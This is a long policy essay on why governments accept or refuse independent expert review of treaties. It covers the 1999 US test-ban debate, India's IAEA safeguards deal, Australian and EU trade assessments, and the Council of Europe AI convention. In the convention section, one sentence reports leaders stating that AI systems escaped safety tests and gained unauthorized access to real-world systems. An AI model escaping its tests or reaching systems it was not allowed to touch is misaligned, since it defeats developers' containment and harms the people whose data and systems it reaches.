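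Hiding such a test is harder than it appears from the table. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, estimated that decoupling a five-kiloton explosion in salt would take a cavity at least 86 metres across. The width needed grows with the cube root of the yield, so a one-kiloton explosion would need a cavity about 50 metres across. To make even that smaller cavity, the evader would have to remove some 65,000 cubic metres of salt without satellites or informants noticing, and then stop radioactive gas from leaking out after the test.

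Identifying a signal is also harder than detecting it. Earthquakes become about ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so analysts searching for events down to magnitude 2.60 must sort through about 70 times as many as they would at 4.45, along with mine blasts. In August 1997, stations in Russia, Norway, Sweden and Finland detected an event in the Kara Sea, near Novaya Zemlya. It was about as strong as a 0.1-kiloton explosion and raised suspicions of a Russian test. Holum told the Senate committee that analysts had ruled out a nuclear explosion by studying the signals from a distance, even though a major station in the region was out of service.

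### The Senate hearings and vote of 1999

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, and for two years senators held few hearings on it. The Armed Services Committee then held three hearings from 5 to 7 October 1999, and the full Senate voted on 13 October. Joe Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, complained that he could not remember a treaty vote without a substantial committee report.

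The Senate also voted before one of the most relevant reviews was complete. John Warner, the Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said in the Congressional Record for 6 October 1999 that the intelligence agencies were rewriting their 1997 estimate of how well they could monitor a ban, and expected to finish in late 1999 or early 2000. Helms and other Republicans had offered to postpone the vote if Clinton promised in writing not to bring the treaty back during his presidency, but Clinton refused.

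The directors of the three weapons laboratories testified on 7 October. They had to judge stockpile stewardship, a programme that had taken over from test explosions in the 1990s and relied on inspections, laboratory experiments, computer simulations and replacement parts. Their testimony was more complicated than the *New York Times* headline that Senator Jeff Sessions quoted in the debate, "Experts Say Test Ban Could Impair Nuclear Arms Safety".

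In *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, Bruce Tarter (1999), who directed Lawrence Livermore, gave the programme an "excellent chance" of keeping the weapons reliable if it had steady support. He added that it was "not a sure thing", because the new tools had to be ready before the people with test experience retired. John Browne of Los Alamos was confident that a fully funded programme would succeed, but in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (1999) he also listed budget shortfalls and a growing number of defects that were lowering his confidence every year. Robinson, the most doubtful, said that nobody could prove the programme would work, and that to give up testing was "to live with uncertainty".

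Senators then questioned the directors, and both sides could claim support from the answers, as shown in the parts of the transcript that Warner and Biden read into the Congressional Record. Warner asked when the new tools would be good enough (transcript, p. 50). Browne said between 2005 and 2010, Tarter agreed, and Robinson guessed 10 to 20 years. Levin asked whether they would accept stewardship in place of testing if they could rely on "Safeguard F" (pp. 59–60). Safeguard F was Clinton's commitment to consider leaving the treaty if the government could no longer certify a crucial weapon as safe and reliable. All three said yes, Browne on the condition that funding continued.

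Both senators quoted accurately. Warner had evidence that the programme was unfinished, and Biden had evidence that its managers would still work without tests. On 8 October the laboratory directors tried to settle the matter. In *Joint Statement by Three Nuclear Weapons Laboratory Directors*, Robinson, Browne and Tarter (1999) said that the weapons were safe and reliable and that a fully supported programme could keep them so, though this could never be guaranteed.

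The directors' testimony did not amount to a recommendation on the treaty. Tarter told Levin that he could testify only about stewardship: "It is your job, about the treaty." Robinson called the acceptability of the risk "a policy issue". The press and some senators wanted the directors to say whether the ban was safe, but the directors had answered a narrower question.

The directors' independence was also open to doubt. Sessions noted that they worked for the president who had signed the treaty, although Robinson said that laboratory directors traditionally did not have their testimony vetted. They also had an interest in the stewardship programme, which Madeleine Albright, the Secretary of State, said would bring the laboratories $45 billion over ten years. That might have made them too optimistic about stewardship, or readier to warn of what would happen if Congress cut its budget.

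The treaty needed 67 votes and got 48, with 51 against and Senator Robert Byrd voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it, according to International Information Programs, a State Department news service. Even so, Warner said afterwards that there was "no technical urgency" to resume testing.

### The Academy's two reports

After the defeat, the Clinton administration asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the technical objections. Eleven people worked on the report for about two years under John Holdren, a Harvard specialist in science policy. They included former directors of Los Alamos and Sandia, a retired admiral and a leading seismologist. Another member, Spurgeon Keeny, had run the Arms Control Association, which campaigned for the treaty.

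The panel concluded in 2002 that the United States could maintain its weapons without periodic tests by inspecting them closely and rebuilding faulty parts to the original specifications. It judged the weapons safer and more reliable than when testing stopped in 1992. It also found that the monitoring network could rule out tests above one or two kilotons anywhere with high confidence, even if a country tried to conceal them. Experienced nuclear powers might hide a test of that size but would learn little from it. Newer ones, such as India and Pakistan, would need help to hide it at all.

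The panel's instructions did not cover whether the United States should ratify, and Physics Today quotes Holdren as saying that ratification involved military and political issues outside the panel's mandate. But the panel also compared the worst outcomes with and without a treaty and concluded that a world without one would threaten American security far more, which comes close to answering the question.

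In 2009 the Obama administration asked the Academy to update the report, and the public version appeared in March 2012. Ellen Williams, a physicist who was then chief scientist at BP, led nine members, including a former commander of US nuclear forces, a former head of the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, and Tarter. They were more confident than their predecessors about both problems. They found that monitoring had improved and that the country could maintain its weapons without tests for the foreseeable future if it kept paying for the work. They judged that Russia and China would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton before trusting a radically new strategic weapon, and that the United States would probably detect those tests even if the two countries tried to hide them.

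These panels were more independent than the laboratory directors, but they drew their members from a small group. Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, sat on the JASON panel and both Academy panels. Few people outside the laboratories have both the knowledge and the security clearance for this work, so a sceptical senator could reasonably suspect that panel members were reviewing their own earlier advice.

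### Disagreements about numbers and about risk

Kathleen Bailey and Thomas Scheber, two critics of the treaty, argued in 2011 that a state could escape detection by decoupling tests of one to two kilotons. Bailey had worked at Livermore and at the government's arms control agency. The Academy's panel had already accepted in 2002 that an experienced nuclear power might hide a test of about that size. In the 1999 debate, Helms had put the limit a little higher, at "a few kilotons".

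The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what a hidden test would achieve. Bailey and Scheber thought low-yield tests could bring real military advantages, while the Academy panels thought experienced testers would gain little. Part of this is a factual question for weapon designers, and the rest depends on how much possible gain for Russia or China a government will tolerate. The Congressional Research Service separates the two questions by using "monitoring" for what instruments can detect and "verification" for whether that is good enough for security.

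Holum called the treaty "effectively verifiable" because any test the United States missed would be too small to undermine its deterrent. Warner applied a much stricter standard. He held that the Senate should not ratify the treaty as long as there was "a reasonable doubt" that it served the national interest. To meet that standard, a panel would have to eliminate doubt, which nobody can do for an ageing warhead or an undetected cavity. A senator who weighed the risks of ratifying against the risks of refusing could accept the same evidence and vote for the treaty.

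The dispute over the stockpile was more factual. Six former secretaries of defence, whose letter appears in the Congressional Record, argued that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline because parts age and exact replacements become unavailable. About a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Helms added that the United States had rebuilt two older warheads, the W52 and the W68, relying on simulations, and that both fell well short of their predicted yield when tested. Defenders of the ban replied that the laboratories had found serious faults since 1992 and fixed them without a nuclear explosion.

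Later experience supports the defenders. By 2008 the government had completed twelve annual assessments, and each found the weapons safe and reliable. The 2012 panel, which had more evidence than anyone had in 1999, reached a similar conclusion. Critics can fairly object that the institutions that maintain the weapons also assess them, and that only an explosive test would settle the question. But the critics expected confidence to decline steadily, and the official record does not show that.

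### What the reviews changed

Expert work most affected the treaty's terms and monitoring system. Before the treaty was signed, the Group of Scientific Experts supplied much of the monitoring network's design, and JASON strengthened the case for a zero-yield limit. The Academy panels began after the Senate had rejected a finished text that more than 150 countries had signed. They could recommend better stewardship and sensors, but they had no practical way to change the treaty.

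Technical work done after signing did once win over the Senate. In 1974 and 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two treaties that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified them for years, largely because Americans doubted they could measure Soviet yields. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the two governments then negotiated new protocols with on-site inspections. Robinson, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the Senate approved both treaties unanimously in 1990. Only two governments had to agree on the changes, relations between them were improving quickly, and a Republican president was asking for consent.

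It is much harder to find votes that technical advice changed in 1999. The result followed party lines closely. Olympia Snowe, a moderate Republican, cited unproven stewardship methods, so the testimony may have affected her and a few others, but the treaty fell 19 votes short. The Academy's first report did not change the next administration's position either. George W. Bush's officials considered the treaty unverifiable, and in their classified review of nuclear policy in the same period, they asserted that the country might have to test again. President Obama supported ratification but never brought the treaty to a vote, even after the 2012 report.

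### The American position in late 2026

The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Russia, one of them, withdrew its ratification in 2023.

In October 2025 President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing. A year later Washington had still not said clearly whether that meant nuclear explosions, according to *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi. Specialists consulted by Losey for *Experts* (2025) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use their own tests to catch up.

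Decoupling is again central to the debate. KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* reports that the Energy Department maintains China carried out a decoupled test at its Lop Nur site in 2020. NNSA (2026), the department's nuclear weapons agency, announced on 30 September 2026 that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield tests. The explosives were in a large cavity about 300 metres down, and instruments recorded how much of the signal escaped.

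## Why have governments refused independent review?

Governments that refuse an outside review of a treaty usually still have expert advice. India's own nuclear scientists negotiated its 2008 agreement on nuclear inspections, and Australia's trade department wrote an analysis of a Pacific trade agreement. Both governments refused a review by people who had not worked on the deal. The European Commission, by contrast, refused to study how a trade agreement with Vietnam would affect human rights there. It hired consultants to study a trade agreement with Mercosur but closed the deal before they had finished.

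If a government refuses independent review and relies on its own experts, outsiders can still check the experts' work, provided they can see it and the treaty text. They cannot do this if nobody does a study. A late study may be thorough and independent, but the negotiators cannot use it.

### India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA

In July 2005 India and the United States agreed to open civil nuclear trade. The United States had cut off fuel to India's Tarapur reactors after India's first nuclear test, according to Frontline's *Open secret* (2008). Under the new deal, India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and place the civilian plants under safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organization,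 14 of 22 reactors were on the civilian side.

Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's government depended on the support of four Left parties outside the ruling alliance. These parties disliked India's nuclear deal with the United States but let talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begin in November 2007, on the understanding that a joint committee of the alliance and the Left would see the outcome before finalising its conclusions.

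On 24 June 2008, three retired heads of Indian nuclear bodies asked the government to give the full agreement to the joint committee and to independent national experts who had taken no part in the negotiations (Iyengar, Gopalakrishnan and Prasad, 2008, *Senior Nuclear Scientists Against Rushing To IAEA*). They wanted this done before India sought the approval of the IAEA's board. P. K. Iyengar had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, A. Gopalakrishnan had chaired the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, and A. N. Prasad had directed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the country's main nuclear laboratory.

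The three scientists' first objection was about fuel. A reactor that runs on imported uranium must shut down once deliveries stop and the stockpile runs out. Neither American law nor the agreement between the two governments guaranteed deliveries, and the IAEA had never guaranteed fuel supplies. The Indian government had promised that the safeguards agreement would allow "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped, but had not said what they were. India might withdraw its home-built reactors from safeguards, but only after removing all foreign fuel and parts, and the scientists pointed out that this would not keep the reactors running.

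They also objected that safeguards would be permanent. Reactors India bought abroad would stay under inspection even if the seller stopped supplying fuel.

The third objection concerned reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. India planned to burn that plutonium in a later generation of reactors, and the government had called its right to reprocess non-negotiable. Iyengar and colleagues said the government had obtained "an empty theoretical right", because permission would come only years later, after India had built a special plant. They wanted the main terms settled at once. They wanted the same for the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that can give inspectors much wider access, because they expected India to lose its bargaining power once its reactors were under safeguards.

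The three scientists were independent of the negotiators but not neutral. They had opposed the deal for some time and had already put their case to Singh in person. Their statement also argued that imported reactors would cost almost three times as much to build as conventional power stations, and that American law would constrain India's foreign policy. Oneindia's news agency report, *Three top scientists against India rushing to safeguards agreement*, treated the statement as an endorsement of the Left. The government could reasonably have refused to let these three men judge the agreement, but they had asked for a wider group of experts.

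### The Indian government's answer

Pranab Mukherjee, the external affairs minister, rejected the Left's request for the full text in a letter of 8 July. According to Rediff's *Full text of IAEA agreement can't be shared* (2008), he called it a "privileged document" that India and the IAEA's secretariat held in confidence. He said the committee had received written summaries at three meetings, and members who wanted to read the text would have to join the government. In a statement carried in Outlook India's *IAEA Text*, the Left parties replied that they needed to see the text this time because the government's claims about its earlier agreement with the United States had not matched the wording.

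Confidentiality was a poor excuse for refusing review. *India sends safeguards agreement to IAEA Board* (Varadarajan, 2008) reported that the IAEA had not stopped India from circulating the safeguards agreement. T. P. Sreenivasan, a former Indian ambassador to the agency, said India itself had decided to classify it.

The government had a better reason for refusing review, but it was awkward to give in public. *Left queries on safeguards thrust spotlight on corrective measures* (Varadarajan, 2008) reports that the government felt vagueness kept foreign critics at bay. India still needed an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that decides by consensus. Opponents of the deal in India wanted assurance that the country could withdraw its reactors from safeguards if fuel supplies stopped, while American non-proliferation specialists wanted assurance that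 it could not. Leaving the phrase "corrective measures" undefined let the government avoid contradicting either group. A published expert review would have had to explain what the phrase allowed, and either answer could have lost India support it needed.

Singh also gave a constitutional reason. *How the Indian prime minister broke his promises to Parliament*, a hostile column, quotes him as saying that he had only asked the Left to let him finish negotiating and would come to Parliament before putting the agreement into operation. Governments commonly claim this freedom to negotiate in foreign policy, but the IAEA text was effectively finished by then.

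Despite the refusal, the text leaked onto the internet on 11 July, two days after India sent it to the IAEA's board. Mukherjee had said that the process would wait until the government won a vote of confidence. On 12 July the government's nuclear scientists answered the critics at a press conference. R. B. Grover, one of the negotiators, agreed that the IAEA did not supply fuel, but said that India would write supply guarantees into its contracts with the countries that sold it reactors. Anil Kakodkar, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, described several layers of protection, including a fuel stockpile to last each reactor's lifetime. *Perpetuity of safeguards only with perpetuity of fuel supply* (Varadarajan, 2008) quotes him as calling corrective measures "unspecified sovereign actions".

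Both groups of scientists therefore agreed that the safeguards agreement did not itself guarantee India any fuel, but they disagreed about whether contracts and a stockpile would be enough. That depended partly on how far India could trust its suppliers after another nuclear test.

### The warnings and the record since 2008

The published text supports the critics on permanent safeguards. Kakodkar said the agreement would "cease to hold" if fuel supplies were disrupted, according to Rediff's *The IAEA safeguards agreement explained* (2008). But paragraph 32 of the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) ends safeguards on a listed plant only after India and the agency jointly determine that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. Under paragraph 11, any nuclear material used in a listed plant also comes under safeguards,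 so switching to Indian uranium would not remove the plant from safeguards.

The phrase "corrective measures" appears only in the preamble. Shiv Shankar Menon, the foreign secretary, correctly replied that international law treats a preamble as part of a treaty's text when interpreting it. However, a preamble normally guides how the operative clauses are read and does not override them. Frontline concluded that India could not withdraw any listed reactor. The Carnegie Endowment (2008), an American research institute, thought the phrase obviously referred to withdrawing home-built reactors if fuel ran short. Informed readers could thus reach opposite conclusions about one of the agreement's most important clauses.

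The text also contained a protection that the three scientists, who had not been allowed to read the draft, did not mention in their statement. Under paragraphs 13 and 14, India decides which plants to list and when. It could keep a reactor off the list until it had signed a satisfactory fuel contract, which gave it some of the bargaining power that the scientists feared it would lose.

Singh's government won its confidence vote on 22 July by 275 votes to 256. The IAEA's board approved the agreement on 1 August after one day's discussion, and its director general said the text satisfied "India's needs while maintaining all the agency's legal requirements", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves India safeguards* (2008). The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted its exemption in September. India signed the agreement in February 2009, and it entered into force that May. Outside experts had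 more than six months to study the leaked text before India signed it, but the board had approved the wording within three weeks of the leak.

The feared loss of fuel has not happened. India has since bought uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada, among others, and used it in home-built reactors that had been short of fuel. Nor has it tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, which would be the most likely cause of an interruption in supplies. The dispute over corrective measures remains open because India has never had to use them.

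The warning about the Additional Protocol proved wrong. In 2009 India signed a protocol that mainly covers information about exports and is much narrower than the standard one for countries without nuclear weapons. India still had bargaining power after the board approved its safeguards agreement.

The scientists were more accurate about reprocessing. The safeguards agreement sets out how inspectors would monitor a reprocessing plant, including continuous inspection of large ones, but it does not give American consent to reprocess. India and the United States agreed on the terms of that consent separately in 2010, and those terms require new plants under safeguards. But the IAEA had no power to give American consent, so even a perfect safeguards agreement would have left the decision to the United States.

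They were also right to doubt that imported reactors would soon bring energy security. No American company has completed a reactor in India under the deal, and the large imported reactors now running there are Russian ones that India ordered before the deal. The deal's main benefit has been imported uranium.

### Australia's two-stage proposal

In 2010, Australia's Productivity Commission first proposed independent analysis of all major trade agreements. Its chairman described a revised version of the proposal to a parliamentary committee on 21 July 2015.

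The Australian Productivity Commission's *Chairman's Opening Statement* (2015) argued that trade agreements had become so complicated that nobody could tell whether they were worthwhile: "The net gains may be positive, but how would we know?" Its example was rules of origin, which determine whether a product counts as coming from a partner country and so qualifies for a lower tariff. Australia's agreement with Singapore had a single rule with three tiers, while its agreement with South Korea had about 5,200 separate rules. Trade agreements also increasingly covered patents, labour standards and the rights of foreign investors.

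The first stage would begin after the cabinet decided to open negotiations. Analysts independent of the negotiators would estimate the effects of several realistic outcomes and publish the estimates as a benchmark. They would assume that the other country would get the same exceptions and delays it had obtained in recent deals, and would check whether clauses on patents or investor lawsuits solved a real problem. The second stage would begin when the text was final but unsigned. The analysts would compare it with the benchmark, explain any differences and indicate what they might cost. Parliament's treaties committee would then receive the published result.

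Suppose the first study predicted that a partner would remove its beef tariff within ten years and leave patent terms alone. If the final agreement gave the partner twenty years and lengthened patent terms, the second study would report both changes. The Productivity Commission thought the second study could take around four months because it would be mostly qualitative, provided the first had been thorough. The chairman noted that the US Congress was expected to have about the same time to consider the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries.

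Andrew Robb, the trade minister, refused an independent assessment of the TPP in February 2016, the month the twelve countries signed it. He argued that a study would not persuade the agreement's opponents and that much of the deal was hard to model. Scott Morrison, the Treasurer, also refused. His refusal mattered because the Treasurer decides which public inquiries the Productivity Commission holds.

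Robb was probably right about committed opponents. The American laboratory directors' testimony on the test ban, for instance, changed few senators' votes. But the Productivity Commission did not expect to convert campaigners; it thought members of parliament would have better evidence and negotiators would be more disciplined if they knew someone would assess the result before signature.

His point about modelling was stronger. Economists can model a tariff cut as a change in price, but a rule on patents or investor lawsuits has no obvious price. Two parliamentary committees that examined the successor to the TPP in 2018 found that the available models allowed contradictory interpretations and gave little information about health, the environment or effects on women. Giovanni Di Lieto, a lecturer in international business, said that economists lacked the tools to answer some of these questions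 (Cornish 2018, *Australian government inquiries question impact models for TPP*).

However, the proposal already accounted for much of this difficulty, because its second stage did not need a new model. The government itself cited an outside model's estimate of income gains in its analysis of the successor agreement. Such figures cannot justify the deal if they are too uncertain for an independent reviewer to use.

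Some politicians also doubted that the Productivity Commission was impartial. It preferred Australia to cut its tariffs without waiting for other countries to do the same, which made it sceptical of negotiated deals. Its chairman denied that it opposed trade reform and said another capable institution could do the reviews. A government that distrusted the commission could have accepted the proposal and chosen a different reviewer.

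Timing would have been a problem for the TPP in particular. Negotiators finished it in October 2015 and ministers signed it four months later, which is almost exactly how long the second stage was meant to take. But nobody had done the first stage, since the talks had begun years earlier. Reviewers would have had to create a benchmark after the fact, so four months was probably too short.

### What Australia did next

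The United States withdrew from the TPP in January 2017, and the other eleven countries signed a revised version in March 2018. The Australian Parliament's treaties committee reported on it that August, and a Senate committee followed in September. Both recommended that the government consider independent modelling, but neither opposed the agreement. The Senate committee also wanted the government to assess how all of Australia's existing trade agreements affected health, the environment and women. Australia ratified the revised version on 31 October 2018.

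Cornish reported that Di Lieto thought the economic case was "not compelling" and expected the agreement to pass for geopolitical reasons. If Di Lieto was right, an unfavourable economic study might not have stopped it. Ministers may accept a small economic loss to strengthen ties with their neighbours, but they should say so if they do.

Australian practice has changed little since. Departments still write the official analyses, and in 2021 the treaties committee's majority was still asking the government to consider independent modelling.

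### Human rights and the EU–Vietnam agreement

In April 2013 two campaign groups, the International Federation for Human Rights and the Vietnam Committee on Human Rights, asked the European Commission to assess how a planned trade agreement would affect human rights in Vietnam. They were worried about poor working conditions and people losing their land. Vietnamese authorities had confiscated farmland for development, which the groups said had left hundreds of thousands of farmers homeless, and new investment could increase the pressure on land. In April 2014 the European Parliament also asked for an assessment.

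When the European Commission refused, the groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions but cannot enforce her recommendations. In March 2015 the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, recommended that the Commission carry out the assessment without delay. The Commission rejected the recommendation at the end of July and concluded the agreement on 2 December.

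The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1409/2014/MHZ* of February 2016 details the European Commission's reasons for not carrying out a separate human rights assessment of its trade agreement with Vietnam. Consultants had studied working conditions in 2009 as part of their review of a proposed trade agreement with the whole of South-East Asia, and the Commission regarded the Vietnam talks as a continuation of that project. It had begun to include human rights in its assessments only in 2011 and did not want to apply the new practice to older negotiations. It also preferred to examine economic, social, environmental and human rights effects together rather than in separate studies.

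The Commission's best argument was that it had other ways to protect human rights. It could raise abuses in regular talks with Vietnam, fund rule-of-law projects, and suspend the trade agreement in response to severe and systematic violations. It also promised to study the agreement's effects on human rights once it was in force. With these measures, the Commission could respond to actual events, whereas a study done in advance would have to rely on predictions.

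The complainants replied that the EU used such suspension clauses only after events like a coup or a flawed election, not for routine abuses. They added that a later study could lead to changes only if Vietnam agreed to renegotiate, and that the deal protected investors for ten or twenty years after it ended.

O'Reilly agreed with the Commission that no law expressly required an assessment, and that a combined study could work as well as a separate one. But the 2009 study covered only some social rights, and nobody had done a combined study that filled the gap. She noted that formal talks with Vietnam had opened on 26 June 2012, a day after the EU adopted a plan to include human rights in its impact assessments. She concluded that the refusal was maladministration, but accepted that an assessment might have found no harm.

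The Commission had enough time for the study the groups requested. They asked for it 31 months before the deal, and the Commission later allowed its Mercosur consultants 14 months for a much larger one. When O'Reilly made her recommendation, only eight months remained. The Commission had kept refusing while it negotiated, so she closed the case with a criticism and no remedy.

The agreement entered into force in August 2020. A few months earlier, the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) was still objecting to the lack of a prior assessment and said it had no guarantee of a later one (*EU-Vietnam Free trade agreement (FTA) & Investment protection agreement (IPA)*).

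### The late Mercosur assessment

The EU and Mercosur had negotiated on and off since 2000. Consultants completed one sustainability impact assessment in 2009. In 2017 the Commission ordered a second, because the first was out of date and did not fully cover human rights. The contract required the consultants to finish by the end of the negotiations, so that their findings could inform the talks.

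| Step | Date | Months from the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Commission receives a first draft of the interim report | December 2017 | 18 before |
| Consultants' report on their methods | January 2018 | 17 before |
| Negotiators reach political agreement | 28 June 2019 | 0 |
| Draft interim report published | October 2019 | 3 after |
| Interim report published | February 2020 | 8 after |
| Draft final report published | July 2020 | 12 after |
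| Final report published | 29 March 2021 | 21 after |

In June 2020 five campaign groups asked the Ombudsman to investigate. ClientEarth's *Complaint to the European Ombudsman* (2020) argued that the Commission should have had the final assessment before it concluded the talks. The Commission replied that October in its *Comments of the Commission on a request for information*, admitting that an assessment should ideally be ready before negotiations end but saying that no law required this. It argued that nobody could predict when the talks would finish, because they had started and stopped for two decades, and that consultants could not rush a serious study of four countries when the negotiations sped up. It also said that negotiators had used the preliminary findings and had met campaign groups regularly.

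This defence is partly convincing. A negotiating team that waits for a report before closing a deal may lose the deal, and Argentina, one of the four countries, elected a new president only four months after the agreement. But the schedule weakens the argument about unpredictable talks. Even counting from October 2017, when the consultants presented a draft of their methods, the planned 14 months would have ended in December 2018, half a year before the deal.

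The Commission said the first draft of the interim report needed many rounds of revision before it was good enough to publish. Those revisions took almost two years. The work may simply have been difficult, but the Commission shared responsibility for the delay because it ordered the study, commented on the drafts and decided when they were ready.

O'Reilly found maladministration again in the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1026/2020/MAS* of March 2021. She accepted that preliminary findings had reached the negotiators but said that the later reports and consultations could not have influenced them. The complainants had pointed out that the consultants dealt with several environmental issues, including deforestation, only in the draft final report. She said that this was the only case since the EU introduced these assessments in which talks had ended without a final report (European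 Ombudsman, 2021). The final report came out ten days after she announced her findings, according to Fern's *EU Watchdog points to Commission “maladministration” in Mercosur sustainability debacle* (2021).

Even an assessment finished on time would not have covered the treaty itself. The European Commission explained that the consultants model two hypothetical agreements at the start and do not later model the real one. Commission officials separately analyse the economic effects of the final text. Nobody outside the Commission would have checked whether the environmental clauses in the final text were likely to work.

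The report came too late for the negotiators to use, but the treaty could still be changed. The two sides added the new commitments on deforestation before they signed it in January 2026.

### How good were the reasons?

Secrecy is a reason to limit who reviews a treaty and what they publish, but it does not justify leaving out independent experts altogether. The American scientists who studied the test ban had security clearances and kept some of their findings secret. Singh's government could have shown the IAEA draft to a few retired nuclear officials on the same terms. These reviewers could have warned him privately that paragraph 32 did not match what his officials were telling the public, without forcing India to define "corrective measures" in front of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But a confidential review would not have satisfied the Left, because its members wanted to judge the text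 for themselves.

The Australian and Vietnamese cases were about trade and involved much less secrecy. Ministers and officials there mainly argued that a study would add little, because it would change no minds or because other safeguards existed. That claim is hard to judge before anyone has done the study, and the people making it had spent years negotiating the deals. An independent body could decide whether a review is worthwhile, as the European Ombudsman tried to do, but it would need to decide early and have the power to require one.

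For Mercosur, the main problem was scheduling. The Commission could have started the second study when talks revived in 2016, or promised not to close the deal without a final report. It did promise not to propose signature before publishing the report. That protected the parliaments that would vote on the treaty but did not help the negotiators.

Nobody knows what the missing reviews would have found. Independent experts might have told India that its contracts and stockpile were adequate, or told Australia that the TPP was a good deal. They might also have found serious faults that ministers then ignored. Later events don't settle the question. India has had no trouble with its fuel supply, but that doesn't show the agreement would have protected it during a crisis. Any abuses in Vietnam since 2020 could have happened without a trade agreement, and finding out whether the agreement contributed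 would take the kind of study that the Commission declined to do.

These disputes are also an unusual sample. They left a public record because someone complained, and most of the complainants already opposed the deals. Governments that accept a review, or drop a bad clause after an expert's warning, attract much less attention. The four cases are therefore weak evidence of how often governments refuse, and none of them shows a treaty failing for lack of a review.

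## Which agreements on AI exist, and would review reach them?

By December 2026, states had concluded one binding treaty devoted to AI, a Council of Europe convention on human rights, but too few had ratified it to bring it into force. The other main commitments are political. The United States and China have agreed to set up an alert channel, their presidents reached a spoken understanding about military decisions, and 35 countries endorsed a declaration on military AI. No government has yet signed a treaty that limits the development of AI.

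Most current legal requirements for review apply only to treaties. They can cover the convention, which contains few technical limits, but not the military and crisis commitments, where a technical mistake could do the most harm.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is an organization of 46 states, separate from the EU, that promotes human rights and democracy. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 after two years of work. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, and representatives of civil society and academia also took part, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. But from early 2023, a group open only to prospective parties did much of the detailed drafting.

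If a city used an AI system to rank families waiting for public housing, the convention would require its country to make sure that someone assessed the risks to the families' rights. The country would also have to make sure that the families could learn enough about the system to challenge a decision and had somewhere to complain. Parties must also keep AI from undermining democratic institutions and adopt transparency rules, for example on identifying AI-generated content.

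The convention lets each state choose most of its methods. It sets no numerical limits, prescribes no test and bans no use of AI, though Article 16 requires each party to assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

The convention also lets governments choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures" and the EU will rely mainly on its own AI Act. The declarations appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

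Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention altogether. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The article also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

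An engineer might have questioned the research exception, because it assumes that an AI system is mostly harmless until somebody releases it. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries said that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The convention might cover such a test, since a break-in can violate the rights of the people whose data the system reaches. But whether a test "could interfere" with anyone's rights depends on how well the developer has contained the system, and the convention includes no method for judging that.

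In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed the EU and 20 states as signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. China had not signed. Only the EU had ratified. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe (2026)).

Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so the convention needs four more ratifications, including at least three from members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, for example, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

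### What experts said before states joined

The Council of Europe's convention on AI had more expert advice than most treaties. Before the negotiations, a committee spent two years studying whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. When the European Commission asked in 2022 for permission to negotiate for the EU, it had to consult the European Data Protection Supervisor. That October, the supervisor called for bans on AI uses that posed unacceptable risks, such as scoring people on their social behaviour.

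In March 2024, just before the last negotiating session, the supervisor warned publicly that the draft was so general that states would apply it in different ways, and regretted that it banned nothing. The negotiators finished the text days later without adding any bans.

The supervisor gave its first advice at the mandate stage, but the EU was only one of 58 participants in the talks. Early advice can shape what one participant asks for, but that may be a small part of what the others accept. The supervisor also focused mainly on people's rights over their data. Nobody had a duty to ask engineers whether the risk assessments that the convention requires would find the risks.

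The European Parliament consented to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). By then the text was almost two years old, and the Parliament could only accept or reject it.

No EU member state has signed the convention individually. The Commission held that the subject fell within the EU's exclusive powers, so the EU joined without them. As a result, the Dutch government did not have to consult its Council of State on a bill to approve the convention, and the French government did not have to write an impact study. A state can lose its national review this way without anyone deciding to abolish it.

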